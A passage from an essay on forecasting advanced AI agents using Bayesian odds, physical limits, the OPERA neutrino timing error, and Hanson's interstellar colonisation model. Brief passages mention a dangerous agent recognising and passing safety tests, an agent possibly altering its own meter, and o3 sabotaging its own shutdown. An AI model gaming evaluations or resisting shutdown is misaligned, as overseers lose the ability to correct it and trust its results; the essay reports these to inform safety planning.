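The prior odds are the probability of the departure divided by the probability of the default, before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the departure is right divided by its probability if the default is right. If a constraint is nine times as likely to hold as to fail, the odds of failure are one to nine. Evidence that is three times as probable if the constraint fails raises those odds to three to nine, which is a probability of 25%.

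The odds and error rates below are illustrative. Nobody can measure the prior odds against a law of nature, but working through rough numbers shows which odds or error rates a conclusion depends on.

### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, physicists announced a result that would have removed a hard constraint, that nothing travels faster than light, if it had been right. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending neutrinos, which pass through rock almost unhindered, to the OPERA detector 730 km away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner, about 18 metres ahead of light.

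They had detected about 16,000 neutrinos, measured the distance to within 20 cm, and synchronised the clocks at both ends with GPS receivers and atomic clocks. They put the total uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds. The result was six times as large as that uncertainty, or six sigma. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large in that direction about once in a billion experiments.

Suppose the prior odds that neutrinos can travel faster than light were one to a million. If they can, OPERA was almost certain to get a result like the one it reported. If they can't, it could still get one through a statistical fluke or an unnoticed error. A fluke was very unlikely, but even a very careful team might have a 1% chance of missing an error that produces such a result. The result is then about 100 times as likely if neutrinos can travel faster than light than if they can't, which raises the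 odds to one to 10,000.

For someone who started at odds of one to a million, a second independent result, counting OPERA's as the first, would bring the odds to one to 100, and a third would make them even. If the chance of an unnoticed error were 10%, reaching even odds would take six independent results.

Earlier evidence supported the low prior odds. In 1987 detectors caught neutrinos from an exploding star, which showed that their speed differed from light's by less than two parts in a billion. OPERA measured a difference of about 25 parts in a million. At that speed, the star's neutrinos would have arrived about four years before its light. They had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's neutrinos, so the 1987 observation didn't rule out OPERA's result, but OPERA found no sign that the effect depended on energy.

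The main cause was a badly connected 8.3 km optical fibre, which carried the time signal from the surface to the detector. The team had measured its delay in 2006 and 2007 as 40,996 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of one nanosecond. When they checked again in December 2011, the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer, because the poor connection let less light through and the electronics responded more slowly. The underground clock therefore ran late, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive earlier than they did.

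A second fault had hidden part of the first one's effect. The detector's clock ran slightly fast, which made some neutrinos seem to arrive up to 74 nanoseconds later than they did. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, so there was no sign that they travelled faster than light.

The team dated the cable fault using muons, particles from cosmic rays, that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The detectors' clocks had disagreed by about 73 nanoseconds from August 2008 until December 2011, which covered the whole period of the neutrino measurements. The one-nanosecond uncertainty reflected how precisely the team had measured the delay in 2006 and 2007, but did not include the chance that the delay had changed since.

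### Why a higher sigma didn't help

Let e be the chance that an unnoticed error produces the result, and p the chance that random fluctuation does. If the result is nearly certain when the departure is right, the likelihood ratio is roughly

1 / (e + p)

More data can make p arbitrarily small but does not change e, so if e is 1%, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100.

| Size of the result | Likelihood ratio if errors were impossible | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of error |
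|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 44 | 31 |
| 3 sigma | 740 | 88 |
| 5 sigma | 3.5 million | 100 |
| 6 sigma | 1 billion | 100 |

OPERA's first analysis couldn't match single neutrinos to the moment they left CERN, because each pulse of the beam lasted 10.5 microseconds. For a follow-up test in autumn 2011, CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, and OPERA timed 20 neutrinos individually. They seemed to arrive 62.1 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds.

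This ruled out a mistake in the statistical treatment of the long pulses. If such mistakes had accounted for a fifth of the 1% chance of error, ruling them out raised the likelihood ratio from 100 to 125, and the odds from 1:10,000 to 1:8,000. But the time signal still came through the same cable, so the follow-up couldn't count as a second independent result, however small its uncertainty.

Seven neutrinos in a different detector provided stronger evidence. CERN's updated statement *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that in March 2012 the ICARUS experiment, which had its own timing system, found that all seven had travelled at a speed consistent with light's. If neutrinos did beat light, ICARUS must have made an unnoticed error. If the chance of such an error is again 1%, the ICARUS result lowers the odds that neutrinos beat light from one to 10,000 back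 to one to a million. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had measured speeds consistent with light's.

The OPERA team handled its result well by publishing it, declining to interpret it, and asking others to check it. A forecaster should react similarly if an AI company announces that its agent has designed a generator that puts out more energy than it takes in. Fifty runs with the same meter count as roughly one result. If the agent could have altered the meter, the chance of an error is also much higher than 1%, and only measurements the agent can't influence should count for much.

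### When a soft constraint should go

Dropping a soft constraint takes far less evidence, because soft constraints fail more often. For example, a forecaster might expect selection to shape a population of AI agents, and put the odds that it doesn't apply at one to four. The forecaster then learns that the company running the agents replaces every copy each night with the original version. If 80% of populations without selection have an arrangement like this, compared with 10% of populations with selection, the likelihood ratio is eight, and the odds that selection doesn't apply rise to eight to four, or two to one.

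The same likelihood ratio would have raised the odds that the light-speed limit is false from 1:1,000,000 to 1:125,000. So evidence that should change a forecaster's mind about selection may barely lower their confidence in a physical law.

At two to one against selection, a forecaster who has to pick one assumption should now leave selection out. It is usually better to forecast both with and without selection and weight the two results by their probabilities. Suppose the agents have a 70% chance of hoarding computers if selection applies and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The weighted forecast was 64% before the news and is 50% after it. Weighting also avoids a sudden jump in the forecast when the odds pass one to one.

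Weighting matters most when a forecast relies on several soft constraints together. If it needs five, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 33%. The forecaster would be right to keep each one when judging it alone, but at least one will probably fail.

People often judge evidence against a constraint only by how well it fits the constraint being false, and forget to consider how probable the evidence would be if the constraint held. For example, AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method is no more probable if P = NP than if P ≠ NP, so its likelihood ratio for that question is about one.

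| Constraint | What would count strongly against it | What would count for little |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of energy, second law | A violation found by several teams with separate instruments | An impressive machine that nobody can explain |
| Light speed | Early signals in several detectors with independent clocks | One detector, at any number of sigma |
| Undecidability and other theorems | A mistake in the proof, or proof that the agent's situation breaks its assumptions | A program that handles every case anyone has tried |
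| P ≠ NP | A proof that a fast general method works | Fast answers to ordinary cases |
| Need for experiments | Correct predictions of new experiments in the same field, made beforehand | Faster analysis of old data |
| Scarcity | An agent that leaves useful resources alone when taking them would cost it nothing | A very large supply |
| An assumed goal | Evidence of how training formed the goal, and choices in which the assumed goal and its rivals would lead to different acts | The agent's own account of what it wants |
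| Selection | Copies that don't vary, or whose traits their successors don't inherit | A few years without visible change |

### What new physics would have to do

Physics is certainly incomplete, since general relativity and quantum theory don't fit together and nobody knows what dark matter consists of. This is the usual argument for ignoring a physical limit. But a forecaster could reasonably put the chance of important new physics at 99% and still give a lower chance that a particular agent gets around a particular limit.

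For an agent to send signals faster than light, the new theory must also differ from the present one in conditions that the agent can create. The difference must affect how fast signals travel, and it must make them faster. The agent must then find the effect and make it useful before the forecast period ends. If these four steps have probabilities of 1%, 1%, 50% and 2%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeed, then multiplying them by 99% gives about one in a million. Someone who thinks that the three smallest numbers should be ten times larger gets about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher but still far below 99%.

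New physics can add limits as well as remove them. In Newton's mechanics, an object can move at any speed. Relativity added the limit of light speed, and quantum mechanics added the uncertainty principle. A forecaster who expects a scientific revolution should therefore consider that it might restrict the agent further.

### Which impossibility claims failed

Confident claims about what can't happen have a poor record. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". A reactor was running nine years later. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Kelvin's calculation as an example of a theory that failed because nobody at the time knew that radioactive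 decay heats the Earth.

No law supported Rutherford's claim that nobody would find a method. Kelvin used sound laws but also assumed that he knew every source of heat. The conservation of energy still held after both mistakes were corrected.

Conservation of energy also survived a direct challenge. In the 1920s, physicists found that electrons from radioactive beta decay carried varying amounts of energy, and some of the energy seemed to vanish. Niels Bohr was ready to give up strict conservation. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried off the rest, and experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. As in the OPERA case, it would have been right to keep the law and look for a missing piece.

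Older laws also tend to remain accurate wherever people had tested them. Ord and colleagues call a theory adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the purpose requires, and Newtonian mechanics still meets that standard for many purposes. For a spacecraft moving at 10 km a second, relativity changes the kinetic energy by less than one part in a billion.

A law can fail badly outside its tested range. Nineteenth-century chemists had good evidence that reactions leave the total mass unchanged, because the change was too small for them to weigh. A forecaster in 1900 who used this law to cap the energy in a kilogram of fuel would have set the cap at about 3 × 10⁷ joules, based on chemical fuels such as coal. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases over two million times as much. So a forecaster needs to check whether the agent will work under conditions that physicists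 have tested. Solar panels and power stations clearly do, but a machine that needs the conditions inside a black hole doesn't.

### When the argument is the weak point

A forecaster who relies on a law that has never failed can still reach a false conclusion from it. Ord and colleagues studied this problem for disasters that scientists had calculated to be extremely unlikely. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. A published calculation gives P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The probability that people need is

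P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we put the chance that it is flawed at only one in a thousand. If it is flawed, we put the chance of the disaster at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's estimate, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

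A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is too low an estimate for most arguments. A study of biomedical papers cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and papers can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a patient's life may depend on the dose.

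An argument can fail in its theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its calculations. The American scientists who tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954 understood the general physics but left one reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. The forecast that advanced civilisations would sleep, which Sandberg helped to write, also failed because of its model rather than its theory, Landauer's principle.

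Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider on Long Island took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a certain disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one, over a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The analysis relied on the survival of the Earth and stars, but observers will always find that their planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets don't. After correcting for this, the estimated risk was still very small.

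*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same reasoning to courts, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A one in a billion chance that the reasoning behind such a number is flawed would be more than 10³¹ times larger than the number itself. Even if the calculation is correct, nobody should use its result as the actual probability.

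We can do better by finding arguments that don't fail together. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any black holes made by CERN's collider would quickly decay. In case that was wrong, they also argued that stable black holes made by cosmic rays would already have visibly damaged white dwarfs and neutron stars, yet these stars survive. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000.

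Conservation of energy deserves more trust than a proof that an agent can't build a certain reactor. The law has passed thousands of tests by different methods. The proof depends on a model of the reactor and a long calculation as well as on physical laws, and it is only as reliable as its weakest part. A forecaster should therefore treat the law as a hard constraint and be much less certain of the proof.

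We can try this on a 2023 forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and concluded that AI able to do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as humans can was 0.4% likely by 2043. They warned that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Forecasters who use such a method can go wrong by overlooking other routes to the same result, or by estimating the probability of a late step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided both mistakes.

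"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates the probability at 0.4%, but a modest doubt about its method matters more than most of the details within that method. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the method was wrong, and that in this case the right figure was 20%, which lies within the 10 to 45% range held by the judges of the contest the paper had entered. The combined probability is then 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%, which is six times the paper's estimate and well above the 1% in its title.

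For ordinary forecasts, the correction is too small to matter. If a forecaster thinks a singleton has a 41% chance of drawing more power than humanity drew in 2026, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed changes the forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A one-in-ten chance could change it by several points. A possible flaw doesn't mean that the opposite conclusion is true. The forecaster still has to estimate P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest part.

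### Unlikely departures with enormous stakes

Some people accept that a departure from a constraint is very unlikely but argue that it should still dominate our decisions because the stakes are so high. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that new physics would let a civilisation create 10¹² times as much of whatever it values, that chance would account for almost all of the expected value. If the possible value were infinite, any probability above zero would be enough to dominate the calculation.

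Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that the value our decisions can create has an upper limit, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light limits how much of the universe anyone can reach, and so limits economic growth. They find a second, far larger limit for value in a much broader sense, which follows from the physics of information and from the fact that the beings who value things are physical. If they are right, large stakes are still finite, and we can weigh them against small probabilities in the ordinary way.

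Joe Carlsmith, in *On infinite ethics*, argues that we have to deal with infinities in practice because we might be able to affect infinitely many people, though he concedes that doing so by ordinary cause and effect would take "funkier science". Sandberg and Manheim set this case aside with their "unless". Their limit assumes the physics is sound, like P(X|A) in the formula, while Carlsmith's worry concerns the other term, which covers the case where the physics is wrong. A person who gives even a 0.1% chance to physics that permits infinite value gets an infinite expected value, even if value is finite in the other 99.9% of cases.

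This calculation doesn't help anyone choose between two plans that each have some chance of leading to infinite value. Both have an infinite expected value, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Ord and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when people objected that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. An unlikely departure from a constraint can decide between plans only if someone explains why it favours one of them.

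High stakes can justify more research or precautions, but they don't make a departure from a constraint more probable, so they shouldn't affect the forecast.

Stakes do belong in the forecast when they are stakes for the agent itself. Suppose an agent values every unit of computation equally, and spending 1% of its resources on looking for exceptions to physical law would give it a one in a million chance of multiplying those resources by 10¹². On average, it would gain a million times what it has now, so it would search. If the value it gets grows only with the natural logarithm of its resources, the same chance is worth about 0.00003 to it, less than the 0.01 it would lose by spending the 1%, so it wouldn't search. Depending on the agent's goal, it can therefore be reasonable to forecast that it will look for exceptions to physical law even if it isn't reasonable to forecast that it will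 find one.

### From observed systems to unobserved ones

Evidence for dropping or trusting a constraint often comes from existing AI systems. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such evidence can establish under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the agent always makes the decision with the best expected result according to its model of how the world works. In the situations where people observe the agent, that model is exactly right about what each decision leads to. The observer can see the agent's decisions, their results and the score it is trying to raise, but not the model.

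Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. A second drug would bring every patient's blood pressure to a level that 40% of them already have. Of that 40%, all recover with B and half recover with A. Of the remaining 60%, a third recover with either treatment. The hospital now gives everyone the second drug, and we want to know which treatment the AI will choose.

The data don't show how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure, so B may be the wrong answer even though it looks obvious. One model that fits all the data implies that 80% of patients would then recover with B and 20% with A, while another that fits just as well implies 40% with B and 80% with A. The AI might have either model, so nobody can rule out either choice.

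Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. In a simple case like this one, let q be the share of observed cases that already meet the new condition, and let r_A and r_B be the success rates in those cases. At worst, B would fail in all the other cases, and at best A would succeed in all of them. An observer can therefore rule out A only if

q × (r_B − r_A) > 1 − q

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the right side is 0.6. If 90% of the cases had already met the new condition, B would have needed a lead of just over 11 percentage points. If half or fewer had met it, no lead would have been enough.

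Present AI systems have hardly ever been able to take control of the world with nobody able to stop them, so q is close to zero for that situation. By this theorem, their record can't rule out either that a system would take control or that it would decline. Another of the theorems shows that when an agent learns that its circumstances have changed but not how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any decision.

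Bellot and colleagues also show that watching an agent in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might take in a new one, as does knowing something about which causes have which effects. The range widens if the agent has learned a substitute for the measured goal. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the agent's past behaviour doesn't limit what it might decide in a new environment.

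These are worst-case results, which cover every model that fits the data, however contrived. An observer who thinks some models are much more plausible than others can still use the agent's record to update the odds. The likelihood ratio determines how far the odds should move. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 safety tests. A harmless agent would almost certainly pass them, but so would a dangerous one that recognises tests and tries to pass them. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, and another thousand such tests would barely change the odds. If the agent couldn't recognise the tests, and half of all dangerous agents would fail at least one, passing them all would double the odds that it is harmless.

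Weaker systems are more useful for refuting claims that something never happens than for showing how a stronger agent will behave. One well-checked case, such as o3 sabotaging its own shutdown, is enough to refute such a claim. But a thousand cases of good behaviour in an office can't establish how an agent will behave once it no longer needs the office.

### Forecasters and planners

A forecaster and a safety planner can agree on the probabilities and still be right to make different assumptions. Suppose both think there is an 80% chance that an agent would need at least a year of experiments before it could make a certain weapon. The forecaster can reasonably predict that it will take at least a year. But if the planner assumes the same and relies on defences that need a year's warning, there is a 20% chance that the defences will come too late to protect people.

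If the soft limit has a 20% chance of failing, and a defence that works without the warning would then prevent a $10 million loss, that defence is worth up to $2 million. If a hard constraint has a one in a million chance of failing, a defence against the same loss is worth only $10. Planners can therefore rely on the light-speed limit. Mars never comes closer to Earth than about 55 million km, so nothing there can react to an event on Earth and affect us in under six minutes.

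Sometimes the cautious assumption is that the agent can do less. A health ministry might plan to have a superintelligent agent design a treatment within a week of an outbreak. If the agent still needs a year of trials, people will die waiting, so it is safer to assume that the trials will be needed. A planner may therefore assume in one plan that experiments won't slow the agent down and in another that they will. This is consistent because the assumptions are safety margins rather than beliefs about what the agent can do.

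Quoting a safety margin as a forecast causes problems. An engineer who designs a bridge to hold five times the expected traffic isn't predicting that much traffic. If a security report assumes that an agent can break any encryption, readers need to know whether this is a forecast or a safety margin, meant only to produce defences that would survive such an agent.

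## Checking a published forecast: Robin Hanson's interstellar frontier

Robin Hanson published a forecast that uses nearly all the constraints covered so far, and he stated his assumptions and his confidence in them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) applies that model to our descendants a million years from now. Hanson predicts that those at the edge of the expansion will use almost all their resources to move outward faster.

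Hanson predicts only a tendency in the colonists' physical conduct, such as where they settle, how long they stay and how fast they travel. He doesn't try to predict their music or languages, or what kinds of minds they will have. The argument doesn't depend on how intelligent they are, so it also applies to superintelligent agents, as long as there is a population of them.

### What Hanson assumes

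Hanson looks a million years ahead because he thinks inventions are hard to foresee but some limits are already visible. He imagines colonists sending out "seeds", which could be as small as a pollen grain or as large as a battleship. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star or a comet, builds an economy there, and eventually launches more seeds. The table lists his main assumptions with a grade for each.

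| Assumption | Grade | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing travels faster than light | Hard | New physics that colonists can use |
| Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has much the same | Soft | One group keeps a lead |
| Resources lie at scattered oases, and developing several together brings little gain | Soft | Large joint projects work better |
| Travel between oases is costly but possible, and only in fairly short hops | Soft | Travel is too hard, or seeds can go millions of light-years at once |
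| Defending an oasis costs less than invading it | Soft | Attackers can cheaply capture one intact |
| Colonists vary, and their successors resemble them | Soft | All seeds carry exact copies of one agent |
| Nobody can coordinate the colonists at the edge | Soft | A singleton builds the same rules into every seed |
| No aliens get in the way | Soft | The colonists meet some |

The assumption of short hops matters because selection needs many generations to act. If a civilisation could send seeds directly from its home star to every galaxy within reach, there would be only one generation of colonists and hardly any selection. With hops of 10 light-years, crossing the Galaxy takes about 10,000 generations. A one-in-a-million variant with a 1% advantage needs only about 1,390 generations to make up half the population.

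The light-speed limit also makes coordination harder. If colonists leave at 99% of light speed, police with equally fast ships can never catch them, and a message sent ten years later takes 990 years to reach them. Hanson therefore thinks a government has to control colonisation before the first varied groups leave. But a superintelligent agent could check that every seed carries the same code before launching it, so it wouldn't need to catch any of them. For such agents, failed coordination and varied colonists are the weakest assumptions in the table.

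Hanson gives "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. If the seven soft assumptions were independent, a 65% chance for each would give a combined chance of about 5%. He presents the model partly as a baseline for comparing other scenarios. Quoting him as simply predicting that our descendants will use up the universe's resources omits these qualifications.

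### Why the fastest colonists win

Hanson's derivation starts with how many new colonies each colony produces. In simplified form, this is

G = (R − F) / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has gathered by launch, F is the amount needed for the launching equipment, C is the amount needed for each seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip.

If G is above one, a group of colonists can get ahead of everyone else by leaving earlier or building faster seeds, though it will have fewer surviving offspring. Others can overtake that group in the same way, until G falls to one. The colonists at the edge are then those with the highest average speed that still lets each colony replace itself.

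For example, suppose all hops are 10 light-years. Careful colonists stay at each star for 100 years and launch 100 seeds at 50% of light speed, of which ten survive. Hasty colonists stay for 50 years and launch 20 seeds at 80% of light speed, of which one survives. Including stops, the careful group averages 8% of light speed and the hasty group 16%. After 10,000 years the hasty group is almost 800 light-years ahead. The careful group multiplies tenfold with every hop, but only until it reaches stars the hasty group has already taken.

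Durable seeds are extremely valuable in this race. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of launches needed for one arrival to the square root of the original number. Colonists who would need a trillion ordinary seeds would need only a million with half the risk per light-year, or a thousand with a quarter of it.

In Hanson's model, colonists at the edge also spend little on luxuries and don't care what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. They launch only when local growth is slowing, since a colony still growing fast can send more or better seeds by waiting. They accept the risk of losing a single seed, because such losses average out, but are more careful about dangers that could affect a whole region at once.

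### What extra speed costs

The energy needed to get a mass m moving at speed v is

(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) × mc²

The table applies this to a 10 kg probe. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) uses that mass for a small interstellar mission. The table leaves out stops, launcher losses, and the energy needed to slow down.

| Speed | Energy as a multiple of mc² | Energy for 10 kg | Time to travel 100,000 light-years |
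|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.00005 | 4.5 × 10¹³ J | 10 million years |
| 0.1c | 0.005 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ J | 1 million years |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ J | 101,000 years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ J | 100,100 years |

Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes 3.5 times as much energy and makes the probe only 0.9% faster. An agent with no rivals would seldom think this worthwhile, but one in a race might. Imagine two groups that set out at the same moment from stars a distance d apart, and let whoever reaches a star first keep it. If one group is slower by a small fraction ε, the faster group eventually surrounds it, and the slower group gets only a sphere of radius

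r ≈ d / 2ε

With a starting distance of 10 light-years and a 0.9% difference in speed, r is about 550 light-years. The faster group gets everything else.

If both groups spend 50 years at a star after every hop of 10 light-years, the same increase in cruising speed raises average speed by only 0.15%. Cutting each stop by about a month would have the same effect, possibly for far less energy. Hanson's forecast that colonists will spend almost everything on speed therefore doesn't imply that they will travel at 0.999c, because they may gain more average speed from better factories that shorten the stops.

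### What happens behind the frontier

Most colonists eventually have bad luck and fall behind others, who have already taken the best oases. Hanson expects them to gamble, because an average result would leave them behind for good. They would rather take a small chance of catching up than travel at a safe, moderate speed, and they may fight over oases that others have just occupied.

Hanson's two papers differ about what the colonists leave behind. In 1998 he expected large quiet regions with vast unused resources, because anyone left there would hurry after the frontier. In 2008 he thought it likely that a few colonists would sometimes stay. Even from only a few oases, they could repopulate the rest of the region fairly quickly, and it would become "lively and full".

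The race hardly affects this choice, since a group can leave a few settlers behind without losing much speed. So Hanson calls the behaviour of those who stay somewhat arbitrary. This is a large gap in the forecast, because most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier.

### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that the colonists' goals could fill this gap. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations: the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible, and the Eudaimonians, who want the universe to contain many people with rich, happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand just as ruthlessly at first, and start creating happy people once there is nothing left to claim. So the Locusts need not take almost everything, though Hanson's model seems to imply that they will.

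Their seeds would have to carry instructions to do this later. Every seed already has to carry an AI, maps of the sky and a huge library of technology. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might increase a seed's stored data by one part in a billion and slow the seed down by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a tiny fraction of the distance between neighbouring stars.

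The reachable universe extends only about 16 billion light-years, which limits how much they lose from this delay. If the unclaimed stars went on forever, even this delay would eventually lose them nearly everything. The formula for r shows how much the limit helps them if the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart. The figures ignore how the expansion of space changes the race.

| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | Radius of the sphere they get | Their share of the reachable volume |
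|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | Almost half |
| One part in a billion | 5 billion light-years | About 3% |
| One part in a hundred | 500 light-years | Practically none |

Shulman's guess could therefore be a hundred times too low without changing the result much, but not a thousand times too low. Instructions may be light enough. A seed that also had to carry special equipment for making people happy probably wouldn't be. (Random differences, such as the distance to the next star, would often matter more than a delay this small.)

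The Eudaimonians' instructions also have to survive all that copying, but Shulman expected very little drift because computers can correct copying errors. The Eudaimonians would waste some resources too, since burning a star system's fuel could be worthwhile if it let them claim many more systems. They would stop when there was little left to claim, whereas a Locust might dismantle a whole system for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of getting back to the frontier.

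Hanson largely accepted this, but said a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources only if it was patient enough. It would have to compete as hard as anyone, and use its oases for other purposes only after they had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient human.

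Shulman has the better argument, at least for artificial agents that can copy their goals exactly. Hanson's own model also requires some patience from colonists. In 1998 he found that they would wait any length of time for an investment to pay off, provided its returns kept up with the frontier.

One of Shulman's readers raised a different difficulty, that the Eudaimonians might have to use all their resources to defend their oases. This would be a serious problem if invasion took few resources, but Hanson assumes that it takes many. Under his assumptions, selection can determine how colonists travel without determining what they do afterwards, so a forecaster still needs to know their goals to predict what they do once they arrive.

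### Which values would spread

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a 2023 essay, distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. Groups that care most about expansion may gradually gain control of their civilisation's resources. This process stops if the civilisation fixes its values early, for example by giving control to an AI whose goals never change. Only competition with other civilisations then remains, and according to the essay this would probably matter less because it leaves much less room for selection.

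The essay treats Shulman's argument as a good reason to think that selection may be weak in either case, since agents with very different values could all expand first and pursue what they want later. Selection would still remove agents unwilling to take a necessary step. One reader gave the example of a civilisation that must cover half its planets with computer chips to complete its technology, but hates to do it. It would lose to civilisations that didn't mind, unless it could get the same technology another way.

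Vallstrom (2024) argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that selection favours cooperation instead. Two foragers who share their food can both survive a run of bad luck that would kill one of them alone. A forager who already has plenty loses less by sharing, because each extra unit does less good. Vallstrom suggests that old civilisations and very advanced AIs would already have plenty, and so would have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies.

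The evidence for this is mixed and comes mainly from humans. Vallstrom cites findings that wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But he also cites experiments in which people offered others a smaller share as the sum grew, and became less reluctant to lie when lying paid more. Diminishing returns also depend on the goal, and an agent that values every unit of computation equally doesn't have them. Cooperation doesn't have to stop expansion either. Hanson expects that an intense race could produce groups of colonists who cooperate closely to expand faster.

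Selection could favour restraint. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, leaving peaceful ones to settle the Galaxy slowly. Fast expanders might also do better if they stayed inconspicuous, because huge engineering projects would show rivals where the resources were and might make an expander look unwilling to share.

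In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues argued for fast, visible expansion from a different kind of evidence. They estimated that humanity has appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and explained this by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill all the available space, so that species like ours can't appear later. But if they do, nearly all intelligent beings will belong to such civilisations, and it seems surprising that we don't. Whether this is surprising depends on whether we compare ourselves only with young civilisations or with everyone who will ever live. The right comparison is too uncertain to support a confident forecast about which values will win.

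### Searching galaxies for waste heat

We can check these forecasts by looking for waste heat, which many designs would emit as mid-infrared radiation. A civilisation that spread through a galaxy and used most of its starlight would make the whole galaxy unusually bright in the infrared. Crossing a galaxy takes a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so if such civilisations were common, we'd expect to find some galaxies almost fully settled and others empty.

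Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for such galaxies among about 100,000 observed by NASA's WISE satellite, roughly a thousand times as many as the only earlier search covered. None had a civilisation that turned more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight into mid-infrared heat. Only 50 were bright enough for the figure to be above 50%, and they included Arp 220, a dusty galaxy that is forming stars very fast.

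If those galaxies are a fair sample, finding none above 85% in 100,000 means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 have a civilisation above that level. The search can't exclude civilisations that use a few percent of the light in a dusty galaxy, because the dust produces the same kind of radiation. An earlier paper in the series, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), notes that the lack of extremely hot galaxies is also some evidence against an easily tapped source of free energy, because a civilisation with such a source could give off far more heat than its stars supply.

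Radio telescopes can help to tell whether a galaxy's infrared light comes from dust or technology. Young stars heat dust, which glows in the infrared, and exploding massive stars produce radio waves, so most galaxies that are bright in one are bright in the other. Waste heat from machines would add infrared without adding radio. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) used this check on the reddest galaxies and concluded that galaxy-scale civilisations are very rare or don't exist. Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, applied it to galaxies from a newer radio survey. They singled out four sources, two of them little studied, which they kept as possible hosts that need further observation.

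### Seven stars out of five million

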